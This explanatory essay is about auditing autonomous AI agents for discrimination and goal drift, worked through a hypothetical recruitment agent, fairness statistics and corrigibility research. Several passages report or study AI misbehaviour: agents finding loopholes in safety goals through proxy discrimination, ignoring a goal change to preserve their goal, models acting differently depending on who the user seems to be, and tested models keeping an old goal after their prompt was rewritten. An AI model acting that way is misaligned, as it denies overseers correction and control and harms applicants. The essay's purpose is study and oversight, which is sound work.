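# Auditing autonomous AI agents for discrimination and for drift in their goals and values

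## What it means to audit an autonomous AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. While a chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent sends the email, edits the database or places the order itself, and may continue working for weeks. In an audit, an auditor systematically checks a system against a stated standard and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. For an agent with a broad goal, it is particularly important to check how it treats different groups of people and whether its actions still serve the goal its operator set.

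### The agent and its parts

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, turns it into an agent. The operator states the assigned goal, usually in the system prompt, a standing block of instructions that the model receives before anything else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often write such goals in ordinary language, which can leave them vague.

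There is no agreed line between an agent and a chatbot with a few extra functions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, left the definition open and required four properties instead. Each product had to work with minimal oversight, change things outside the conversation, and handle loose instructions across a range of tasks. It also had to pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without help.

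A large retailer might give a recruitment agent the goal of filling 5,000 posts in a year and keeping staff turnover low. The agent would search for candidates, rank them, interview them by chat and reject most of them, all without human involvement. This example is invented, but its elements exist in products already on sale. Staufer and colleagues found that developers advertised 11 of the 30 products for automating business functions such as human resources, sales and support. On some of these platforms, a person first sets up triggers and permissions. After that, a new email or a change in a database can start the agent, and nobody is involved while it works.

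Two retailers could rent the same model and build quite different recruitment agents with it, so testing the model alone would not test either agent. An agent's autonomy depends on how its operator configures it, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), and its tools determine which actions it can take. There is some evidence that these choices matter for safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reviews a test by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for systems that act in a physical or simulated environment, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Studies gathered in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. Neither result concerns hiring. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026)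 argues more generally that good answers from a bare model do not guarantee good conduct from an agent, because the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence for this as preliminary.

### Where such audits come from

Social scientists audited employers for discrimination long before anyone audited software for it. In a well-known experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, giving some applicants names common among white Americans and others names common among Black Americans. The résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from employers.

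During the 2010s researchers applied the idea to software. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues described how outsiders could audit online platforms, for instance with invented user accounts. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested face-analysis products that an earlier audit had criticised, and found that the companies it named had narrowed the gaps in their error rates. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, widened the standard from error rates to ethics. They wanted auditors to monitor a system continuously, examine the organisation around it, and compare the system with the available alternatives.

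A separate line of work covers the most capable, or frontier, models. Developers and outside testers check these for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and look for deception or dangerous skills. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to make such tests more like financial auditing, with independent experts using non-public information to verify a company's safety claims. One of their four risk categories includes systems that cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal, but none is specific to discrimination. Researchers running the hiring experiments had no reason to examine an employer's goal, so an auditor of the recruitment agent has to borrow from both traditions. Neither offers a finished method. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no standard exists for what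 a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves.

### Who audits, and with what access

At least four parties could audit the retailer's agent. The model's developer knows the most about it but has an interest in a favorable result. The retailer, which deploys the agent, sees the applicants and the outcomes but cannot look inside a model that it rents. An independent body has less of a stake but sees only what the others let it see. A regulator can demand records where the law gives it the power.

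A fifth party, the platform vendor, often comes between the developer and the retailer. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls, since the vendor cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. They found documented third-party testing for only 3 of the 30 products they studied. In the United States, the regulator's role has also shrunk. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has withdrawn its 2023 guidance on checking AI tools for unequal effects and cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth.

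The usual worry about internal audits is that they lack independence, but outside auditors can lose their independence too. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that a product team's check of its own product is better called an "evaluation" than an audit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

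An audit's findings depend on how much access the auditor has to the system. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. In the retailer's case, they could submit invented applications and record which ones the agent rejects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats this access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, whatever its inner workings, and because queries are easy to repeat. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are far too many possible inputs to try, that the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of, and that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. The auditor's apparent identity may also affect the results. Krywko reports that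 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, though the effects were small on average.

Casper and colleagues set out three stronger kinds of access:

- Grey-box access opens part of the inner workings, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
- White-box access covers the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour), along with its internal activity and the chance to train it further.
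- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings: training data, documentation, details of deployment, the developer's own test results.

For auditing an agent, the most valuable item in the last group is probably the log, the ordered record of its searches, messages, scores and rejections. A log shows what the agent did to real applicants over months, which a batch of test queries cannot. Not every customer gets one. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of 30 products provided detailed action traces, while 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had hit a limit. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

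### Discrimination and the four-fifths rule

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. If the recruitment agent marks down an application because the name suggests a particular ethnic group, it is discriminating directly, and experiments that change only the name can detect this. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) defines disparate impact as what arises when a policy that is neutral on its face falls disproportionately on members of a protected group. Suppose the agent, instructed to keep turnover low, finds that people with long commutes tend to leave the job early and starts rejecting them. If one ethnic group lives mostly on the far side of the city, the rule will shut out more of that group, even though the agent hasn't used ethnicity.

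The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an agent invites 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants to interview, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024), US federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The agent would have to invite at least 48% of female applicants to meet that threshold.

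The rule is a rough screen, and the EEOC guidelines allow for its limits. If the agent invites 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.75, but inviting one more woman would raise it to 0.83, so the figure means little. With large numbers, the rule can miss a real disparity. If the agent handles 20,000 applicants of each sex and invites 60% of the men and 57% of the women, the ratio is 0.95, which passes the rule. Yet the gap is far too large to be chance, and 600 more women would have had an interview at the men's rate. The guidelines let agencies treat such a gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

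An agent that selects in several stages can pass at each stage and still fail overall. If women's selection rate is 0.93 times men's at each of four stages, the ratio for the whole process is 0.93 to the fourth power, or about 0.75, which fails. The guidelines call for checking the total first, and then the separate stages if the total shows adverse impact. If the agent also searches for candidates, the total can miss people the agent never contacts, because they may never apply and so appear in no selection rate.

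A ratio below 0.8 shows a disparity, but not whether the retailer acted unlawfully or unjustly. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure by validating it, which means producing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance, and should prefer the less harmful of two equally valid procedures. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability, which fall under other laws.

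The guidelines themselves are likely to be repealed soon. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department announced an opinion that they are unconstitutional, on the ground that they push employers towards racial discrimination in order to even out results. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from the rules for federal hiring. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected a final repeal in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact after a repeal, as the Daily Report article points out, since Congress wrote that liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Impact ratios would also remain in use, since New York City's law on audits of hiring software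 requires auditors to calculate them.

### Three sets of values

Asking whether the recruitment agent "has the right values" conflates three things. The first is its assigned goal, which is to fill 5,000 posts and keep turnover low. That goal omits nearly everything else the retailer would say it wants if asked, such as obeying the law.

An agent also has priorities that come from its model's training. The developer has trained the model to be helpful and honest, for example, and to refuse some requests, and these tendencies carry over to every job. "Values" here means a pattern in what the system does. Staufer and colleagues similarly use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without attributing intentions to the software.

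Finally, the people affected have their own values, and they disagree with one another. Store managers want the post filled by Friday, and existing staff want colleagues who stay. Rejected applicants may want a reason for the decision, but they have no say in the system prompt.

Fidelity to the assigned goal and fair treatment of applicants can conflict in a single decision. Suppose an agent is assigned to select applicants who will stay, and the logs suggest that those over 60 leave sooner, but because of its training the model does not use age to rank them. An auditor who measures only fidelity to the goal will record a fault, while one who measures only the treatment of applicants will record a success. Both measurements are correct, so auditors have to state which standard they used for readers to interpret the result.

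### Five things that can change after an audit

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as models, the surrounding software and users' behaviour change. For an agent, it helps to separate five kinds of change.

1. The working context, meaning the text that the model has before it as it works. In its first week the recruitment agent has its instructions and a few applications. By the sixth month it may also have a long trail of messages from managers complaining about people who quit.
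2. The agent's memory and tools. The agent may save a note that candidates from a certain agency leave early, and apply it to everyone from that agency afterwards. Or the retailer may connect a new database.
3. The model's weights. Further training changes them, for instance if the vendor trains the model on the retailer's past hiring decisions.
4. The model behind a name. Most firms reach a model over the internet by calling its name, and the provider can alter or replace what answers to that name. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on just three families of models, so one replacement can affect many agents at once.
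5. The world in which the agent acts. A factory closes and the mix of applicants shifts, or the law changes, as US hiring rules did in 2026. The same agent with the same settings then produces different selection rates, or has to meet a different standard.

The retailer will have trouble noticing some of these changes. Good logs will reveal the first two. If the vendor or the provider changes the model without notice, the retailer may see only that the agent's decisions have shifted, and can't tell whether the model's weights were updated or the model was replaced. Even full access to the agent won't reveal the fifth kind of change unless someone also records who applies, who gets hired and who stays.

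## Why an audit must check both harm and goals, and do so again over time

Even an auditor with a small budget needs to check separately whether the recruitment agent treats applicants acceptably and whether it still pursues the goal that the retailer assigned. The agent could pass either check and fail the other. Both checks also need repeating, because the results may not hold over time.

### Goal and harm come apart

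The table gives one invented case for each combination. In each, the retailer has told the agent to fill 5,000 posts and keep turnover low.

| | No group harmed | A group harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal kept** | The agent finds that people stay longer when they know their shifts in advance, and puts a rota in every job offer. Turnover falls and selection rates stay level. | The agent finds that women aged 25 to 39 take more long leave, which the retailer's records count as leaving. It stops inviting them. Turnover falls. |
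| **Goal lost** | After months of complaints about empty tills, the agent hires whoever can start soonest. Turnover climbs, but no group loses out. | Managers keep asking for people who will fit in. The agent starts matching applicants to existing staff. Turnover climbs, and applicants from ethnic minorities lose out. |

Since all four cases are possible, a good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. The two may still be correlated in practice, but finding out requires measuring both.

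An audit of goals alone would record the top right case as a success, and a very small difference between groups is enough to produce that case. Suppose 15,000 people apply for the 5,000 posts, and 3,000 of them are women aged 25 to 39. Based on the records, an estimated 78% of those women would stay a year, compared with 80% of everyone else. If the agent ranks applicants by that estimate alone, it fills every post from the other 12,000. If it ignored the difference, the women would get about 1,000 of the posts. Excluding them reduces the number of new staff who leave during the year from 1,020 to 1,000.

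Adding "do not discriminate" to the system prompt may not prevent this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent pursuing a goal set by a human may choose a subgoal that the human would disapprove of, and that almost any goal can lead to this. It also predicts that if a safety goal conflicts with the main one, the system will find loopholes in the safety goal. The paper is about disasters caused by far more capable systems, but finding loopholes in recruitment doesn't take much intelligence. An agent that has to ignore age and sex can still use the year of graduation, a gap in employment or a request for part-time hours, which is usually called proxy discrimination.

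*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a real case in which software for finding patients who needed extra care used their recent healthcare costs as one sign of risk. More money was spent on white patients than on black patients with the same needs, so the software gave a white patient and a considerably sicker black patient the same risk level. It identified fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. This could have happened even if the software predicted costs accurately, because the fault lay in treating cost as a measure of health.

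Sometimes an agent does less harm by abandoning its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) built a simulated emergency department in which the system prompt tells an agent to put insured patients first. Deaths of critical patients and messages from the administration push the agent towards treating the sickest first. They score goal drift, the movement of an agent's actions away from its assigned goal, by counting pairs of patients whose order violates the prompt. An agent therefore raises its drift score when it moves a dying uninsured patient ahead of an insured one with a sprained wrist.

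### An advertisement that fewer women saw

A system that faithfully optimises its assigned goal can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, and the best evidence for this comes from advertising. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. Each time, they asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. It appeared about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women.

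Lambrecht and Tucker then looked for the cause of the gap. Views by women led to a click 0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men, so the cause was not a lack of interest among women. It was also not a shortage of women on Facebook, since they were more active there than men. The gap was unrelated to a country's record on women's education, employment or legal equality, which counts against the idea that the software had picked up local prejudice.

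Price was a better explanation. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, on an average bid of 45 cents, and the difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. A possible reason is that women were more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an advertisement, as data from a separate online retailer showed. Shops therefore had reason to outbid a careers website for women's attention, and software that selected the cheapest views found more of them among men.

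Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see Facebook's algorithm, and they call this explanation suggestive rather than conclusive. They found the same imbalance in smaller American tests on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, however, men were also more likely to click, so price may not fully explain the imbalance there.

A recruitment agent with an advertising budget could easily repeat the result. It would buy the cheapest views, as a cost-conscious employer would want, and so reach fewer women. Since selection rates cover only people who apply, an auditor would also need to check who saw the advertisement.

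### A small lead that grows

The harm described so far was present and detectable from the start. Harm can also develop in an agent that starts out fair and keeps the same goal and rules. The recruitment agent finds out whether people stay only if it hires them, so its own decisions determine what it can learn. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) names hiring as one of the areas with this problem and analyzes it mathematically for software that directs police patrols.

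Their model uses an urn of coloured balls, and runs as follows.

1. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crime on record in each.
2. Every day the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.
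4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

Crime in the neighbourhood that the officer didn't visit adds no ball, however much of it there is.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer records the first crime in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of a visit to A rises from a half to two thirds. Such early luck has a lasting effect. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. When the urn starts with one of each, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Starting with more balls, in equal numbers, makes lopsided results rarer, while unequal starting numbers tilt the results towards the neighbourhood with more recorded crime in the past.

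In the hiring version of this model, two groups of applicants, equal in size and equally likely to stay, replace the neighbourhoods, and the agent's memory of its successful hires replaces the urn. On the first day, the agent favours neither group, so its impact ratio is 1. In the long run, the ratio will be at least 0.8 only if the share of hires from the first group settles between four ninths and five ninths. If the memory starts with one success from each group, the chance of that is one in nine.

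When the underlying rates differ, even slightly, the outcome no longer depends on luck. Ensign and colleagues use an example in which the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If the urn holds equal numbers of each ball, 52% of the new balls will be black, since 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11) is about 0.52. Once 60% of the urn is black, 62% of the new balls are, and at 90%, about 91% are. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps climbing towards 100%. If the officer's time were divided in proportion to crime, B would get 52% of it.

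The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, starting the urn with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second. A proportionate policy would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the simulation moved towards sending all of them there. Also counting crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

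A fairly simple remedy is to discount each finding by how hard the police were looking. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If x is A's share of the urn, the chance of adding a red ball is then x(1 − x) times A's crime rate, and the chance of adding a black ball is x(1 − x) times B's. The common factor cancels, so new balls are added in proportion to actual crime. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to about the right level. Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy may fail unless officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. The hiring version would have the same weakness if store managers were quicker to write up poor performance by one group.

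The rule in the urn never changes, but the treatment of the two groups still moves from equal to extremely unequal. So neither a check of the goal nor a fairness test on the first day is enough. A real agent uses far more information than a count of past successes, so an auditor can't use the urn to predict how fast a disparity will grow, or whether it will grow at all.

### When a fairness rule does harm later

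An audit that only recalculates the same ratio every year would miss what happens to people after the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether bank lending rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group leave it better off one step later.

In the simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability r, the expected change is 75r − 150(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only if r is above four fifths. A bank that simply maximises profit will therefore lend only to people whose scores are expected to rise.

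Suppose the bank must then lend to black and white applicants at the same rate. Fewer of the black applicants have at least a four-fifths chance of repaying, so to match the rates the bank has to lend to black applicants with lower chances, eventually including some below two thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would lose 15 credit-score points on average. When Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, the equal-rates rule lowered the black group's average score.

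The result depends heavily on the numbers used. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank became much stricter with everyone, and equal lending rates no longer lowered the black group's average score. A rule that equalises lending only among those who would repay did not lower it in either setting. The paper also shows that fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. It also measures well-being only by the score, so it might miss other benefits of a loan, such as a business the family started with it.

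So this is a good reason to follow up the people whom fairness rules select, but a poor argument against the rules themselves. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to hire at equal rates from every district, and the agent does so by hiring people from the far side of the city for early shifts that they can't reach by bus. Many of them lose the job within weeks and have a dismissal on their record. The impact ratio on the day of hiring is a perfect 1, so an auditor can find the harm only in later records of who still works there.

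Later researchers have tried to build such outcomes into the software. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) treats the later effect of a prediction as something to measure and constrain, and notes that some uses may need both long-term fairness and fairness at the moment of decision. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that fairness needs continuous maintenance when the mix of applicants shifts.

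### Choosing what to equalise

An auditor who accepts all this still has to decide what counts as equal treatment. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the score had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained with an equation that connects four quantities:

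FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the proportion of reoffenders whom it does not label high-risk.

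The equation follows from counting. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person correctly flagged, (1 − PPV)/PPV people are wrongly flagged. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose now that the recruitment agent flags and rejects applicants who seem likely to leave within a year. In group A, 50% of applicants would leave, compared with 30% in group B. In both groups, 80% of the agent's flags are correct, and it misses 20% of the applicants who would leave.

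| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave within a year | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Would have stayed | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 50% | 70% |

Among people who would have stayed, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected as those in group B. The impact ratio is 50/70, or 0.71, so the agent also fails the four-fifths rule.

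The retailer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up another equality. If 80% of flags must still be right in both groups, bringing group A's rate down to 0.09 means missing about 66% of its leavers, against 20% in group B. Alternatively, the retailer could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 and still miss 20% of leavers in both groups, but then only 63% of group B's flags would be right. Chouldechova thinks that letting the reliability of the flags differ may be preferable in some cases. Better engineering can reduce all these errors, but as long as the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, no useful predictor can equalise all three measures.

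The base rates also need checking, because they come from records that have their own biases. Chouldechova points out that court records show who gets caught again, which is not the same as who reoffends. The retailer's turnover figures depend on how managers treat people and on whether maternity leave counts as leaving. If one group's leaving rate changes during the year, an agent that had equal error rates in January may not have them in December.

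Choosing a criterion is therefore an ethical decision, and an auditor should make it before seeing the results and give reasons for it. An applicant who would have stayed has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a manager relying on the flags cares whether they are right. For the recruitment agent, there is a practical reason to start with selection rates. Once the agent rejects the people it flags, nobody learns whether they would have stayed, so neither the false positive rate nor the reliability of the flags can be observed. To estimate them, the retailer would have to hire a random sample of flagged applicants, which would be worth doing, though few employers are likely to volunteer.

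### Means that become ends

The opposite failure is that the agent abandons its goal. One proposed cause is intrinsification, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) describe in *Technical Report* as a system adopting an instrumental goal, one that served only as a means to something else, as a permanent objective. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses intrinsification as a possible source of goal drift in AI systems.

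Suppose the recruitment agent learns that people who spent a long time in their last job tend to stay, and starts to favour them. At first this helps reduce turnover. Then the retailer changes its shifts, and time in the last job no longer predicts who will stay. An agent still pursuing lower turnover would drop the preference. If favouring these applicants has become a goal in itself, the agent will keep doing it, to the disadvantage of young people and of parents who have been out of work. This puts it in the bottom right of the table, with the goal lost and a group harmed.

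The two agents look alike on any single day. An auditor can tell them apart by giving the agent test records in which long service no longer predicts staying, and checking whether its choices change. Arike and colleagues used a related method. They told agents to follow a temporary goal and then return to the main one, and found some drift in every model they tested. They present this only as a way to study early signs of intrinsification, and the *Overview* describes its discussion of goal drift as speculative.

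### Changes that an operator should want

An ideal agent would sometimes change its priorities. In the 1930s many employers refused to hire married women, and an agent that had kept such a policy ever since would be harmful. Goals can also change for the worse, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites Germany under the Nazis as a society where this happened. An auditor who finds that an agent's priorities have changed therefore has a reason to investigate, but can't yet call the change a fault.

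Goal stability can itself be dangerous. An agent will usually achieve less of its current goal if someone gives it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reviews the literature on such incentives and lists goal preservation among them, alongside self-preservation. Suppose the retailer decides to hire 2,000 temporary workers for Christmas. That will raise turnover, so an agent whose only goal is low turnover would meet it better by ignoring the message announcing the decision.

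Corrigibility guards against this. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, which calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentive to resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out more detailed conditions for shutdown. The agent must stop when someone presses the shutdown button, must not keep people from pressing it, and must not try to get it pressed. Otherwise, it should carry on with its task as normal.

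Designing such an agent has proved difficult. One early idea, utility indifference, compensates the agent with a reward when it receives a shutdown instruction, so that it gains nothing by preventing the instruction. According to *Human Control* (2023), such an agent may still neglect the shutdown mechanism or create other agents that resist correction. None of the algorithms in that review met all of Soares's criteria. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer and proves that it works in a large class of simulated worlds, but a sufficiently hostile world can still break it. *Core Safety Values* instead ranks five objectives in strict order, with deference to humans first and the task last. These proofs concern idealised agents that maximise an explicit quantity. They suggest useful questions to test on an agent built on a language model, but they don't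 guarantee how it will behave.

An agent may score well on keeping its goal because it resists all influence, including its operator's. Menon and colleagues warn that agents resistant to drift "may also lack corrigibility", and two of the models they tested kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers had rewritten the system prompt. An audit of goal-keeping therefore needs a second test, in which the operator changes the goal and the agent should adopt the new one.

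An auditor could separate legitimate changes from faults by asking who authorised the change, whether anyone disclosed it, and whether the people it affects would accept it. The first question has some support in theory, since Holtman defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't resist changes by "authorized parties". If the retailer's head of personnel rewrites the prompt to comply with a new law, the change passes. If a hundred complaints from store managers have gradually had the same effect as a new prompt, that change fails, because none of them had the authority to set hiring policy. The answer is less clear when the retailer, the platform vendor and the model's developer each control part of the agent, so their contracts ought to specify who may change what.

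Disclosure matters because even an authorised change, such as a provider's update to its model, can make earlier test results out of date.

Acceptance is the hardest test to apply. Hardly anyone accepts a rule that has just kept them from getting a job, so asking rejected applicants would rule out almost any policy. It would be fairer to ask people who might apply, before they know how the rule will affect them, or a union or other body that represents them. Without some test of this kind, nearly any policy could be excused because it was authorised and disclosed. If the retailer's board openly ordered the agent to prefer applicants under 30, the order would meet both conditions, and a corrigible agent would obey it. *Core Safety Values* describes corrigibility as an "amoral" target for this sort of reason, since it makes an agent open to correction without ensuring that the corrections are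 good.

### One audit or two

Someone could accept these arguments and still prefer two separate audits. Measuring discrimination requires knowledge of statistics and employment law, while testing whether an agent keeps its goal requires long simulated tasks and knowledge of how models fail. Few people are good at both. A combined team might neglect the subject it knows less well, or judge a weak result on one less harshly because of a strong result on the other. Separate reports would also make it clearer who is responsible for each finding.

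These are good reasons to keep the specialists and publish two verdicts, but weaker reasons to let the teams work in isolation, as the advertising case shows. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that inspecting the algorithm's code would probably have revealed only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down, so a goal specialist would have passed it. A fairness specialist would have found the gap between men and women, but might well have blamed prejudice in the software and recommended a remedy that didn't address the prices.

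Remedies can also interfere with each other. If the fairness team gets the retailer to add a rule on selection rates, the agent has a new goal, and earlier tests of whether it keeps its goal no longer apply. If an emergency-room agent already puts insured patients first and the other team trains it to resist pressure, it will favor those patients more reliably than before. Each team needs to retest after the other's repairs.

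The two teams should at least examine the same version of the agent and share its logs. If the fairness team tests in March, the provider replaces the model in April, and the goal team tests in June, the teams will have tested two different agents.

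## Experiments on discrimination in agents' decisions

The fairness team's basic tool is the paired-profile test, which gives a system cases that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. It derives from the résumé experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan ran on employers. With software, a researcher can run thousands of these tests in an afternoon and repeat exactly the same one, whereas an employer would notice the repetition.

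### How a paired-profile test works

A test of the recruitment agent could run as follows.

1. The experimenter writes a fictional application, say from someone with six years in shops and an eight-month gap, with nothing in it to suggest race or sex.
2. She makes copies that differ only in the name.
3. She submits each copy in a separate conversation, so that the model can't compare them and even out its answers.
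4. She submits the same copies again, with the same names. This gives her the noise floor, which is how much the answers differ between repeated runs on the same input.
5. She does this for many applications and checks whether the differences between names exceed the noise floor.

The fourth step matters because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. An application that scores 71 on one run may score 75 on the next.

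The test has several versions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the model chooses between a neutral résumé and a copy containing a subtle cultural cue. The experiment runs each comparison twice with the order swapped, in case the model tends to choose whichever résumé comes first. An unbiased model would choose the altered copy half the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has the model rate how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate, which is closer to what an agent does when it searches for people who haven't applied.

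If decisions vary with the names, the names are the cause, because nothing else in the application changed. But the test can only find direct discrimination. It would miss the disparate impact of a rule against long commutes, because every copy of an application has the same address.

### What models say and what they do

Asking a model what it thinks of different groups and grading the answers would take less work than testing its decisions. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compared such answers with the decisions the same models made.

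To measure stated bias, the researchers told a model that someone had made a certain choice, such as leaving home before a possible flood, and asked which group the person most likely belonged to. The model could answer "unknown". To measure bias in decisions, they had the model invent 100 characters for each group, with names, backgrounds and personalities, and then make the choice as each character. The four choices were whether to evacuate, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. Each choice was tested with groups defined by gender, race and politics, which made 12 cases per model.

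Their measure, the demographic parity difference, is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. If 90% of female characters and 60% of male characters evacuate, and the rate for non-binary characters is in between, the difference is 0.3.

| Model | Stated bias: significant cases | Stated bias: average gap | Decisions: significant cases | Decisions: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.81 | 2 of 12 | 0.07 |
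| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0.00 | 9 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.55 |

Stated bias almost disappeared over these four generations of OpenAI's models, but the gaps in decisions remained. When GPT-4o played characters facing the protest, 99 of 100 Asian characters stayed away as advised, while no Black or Native American characters did.

Li and colleagues conclude that bias in decisions grew as the models advanced, but nearly all of the growth came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the average gap barely changed after that. GPT-3 scored well partly because its characters mostly made the same choice regardless of who they were. A safer conclusion is that whatever improved the models' answers did little to reduce bias in their decisions.

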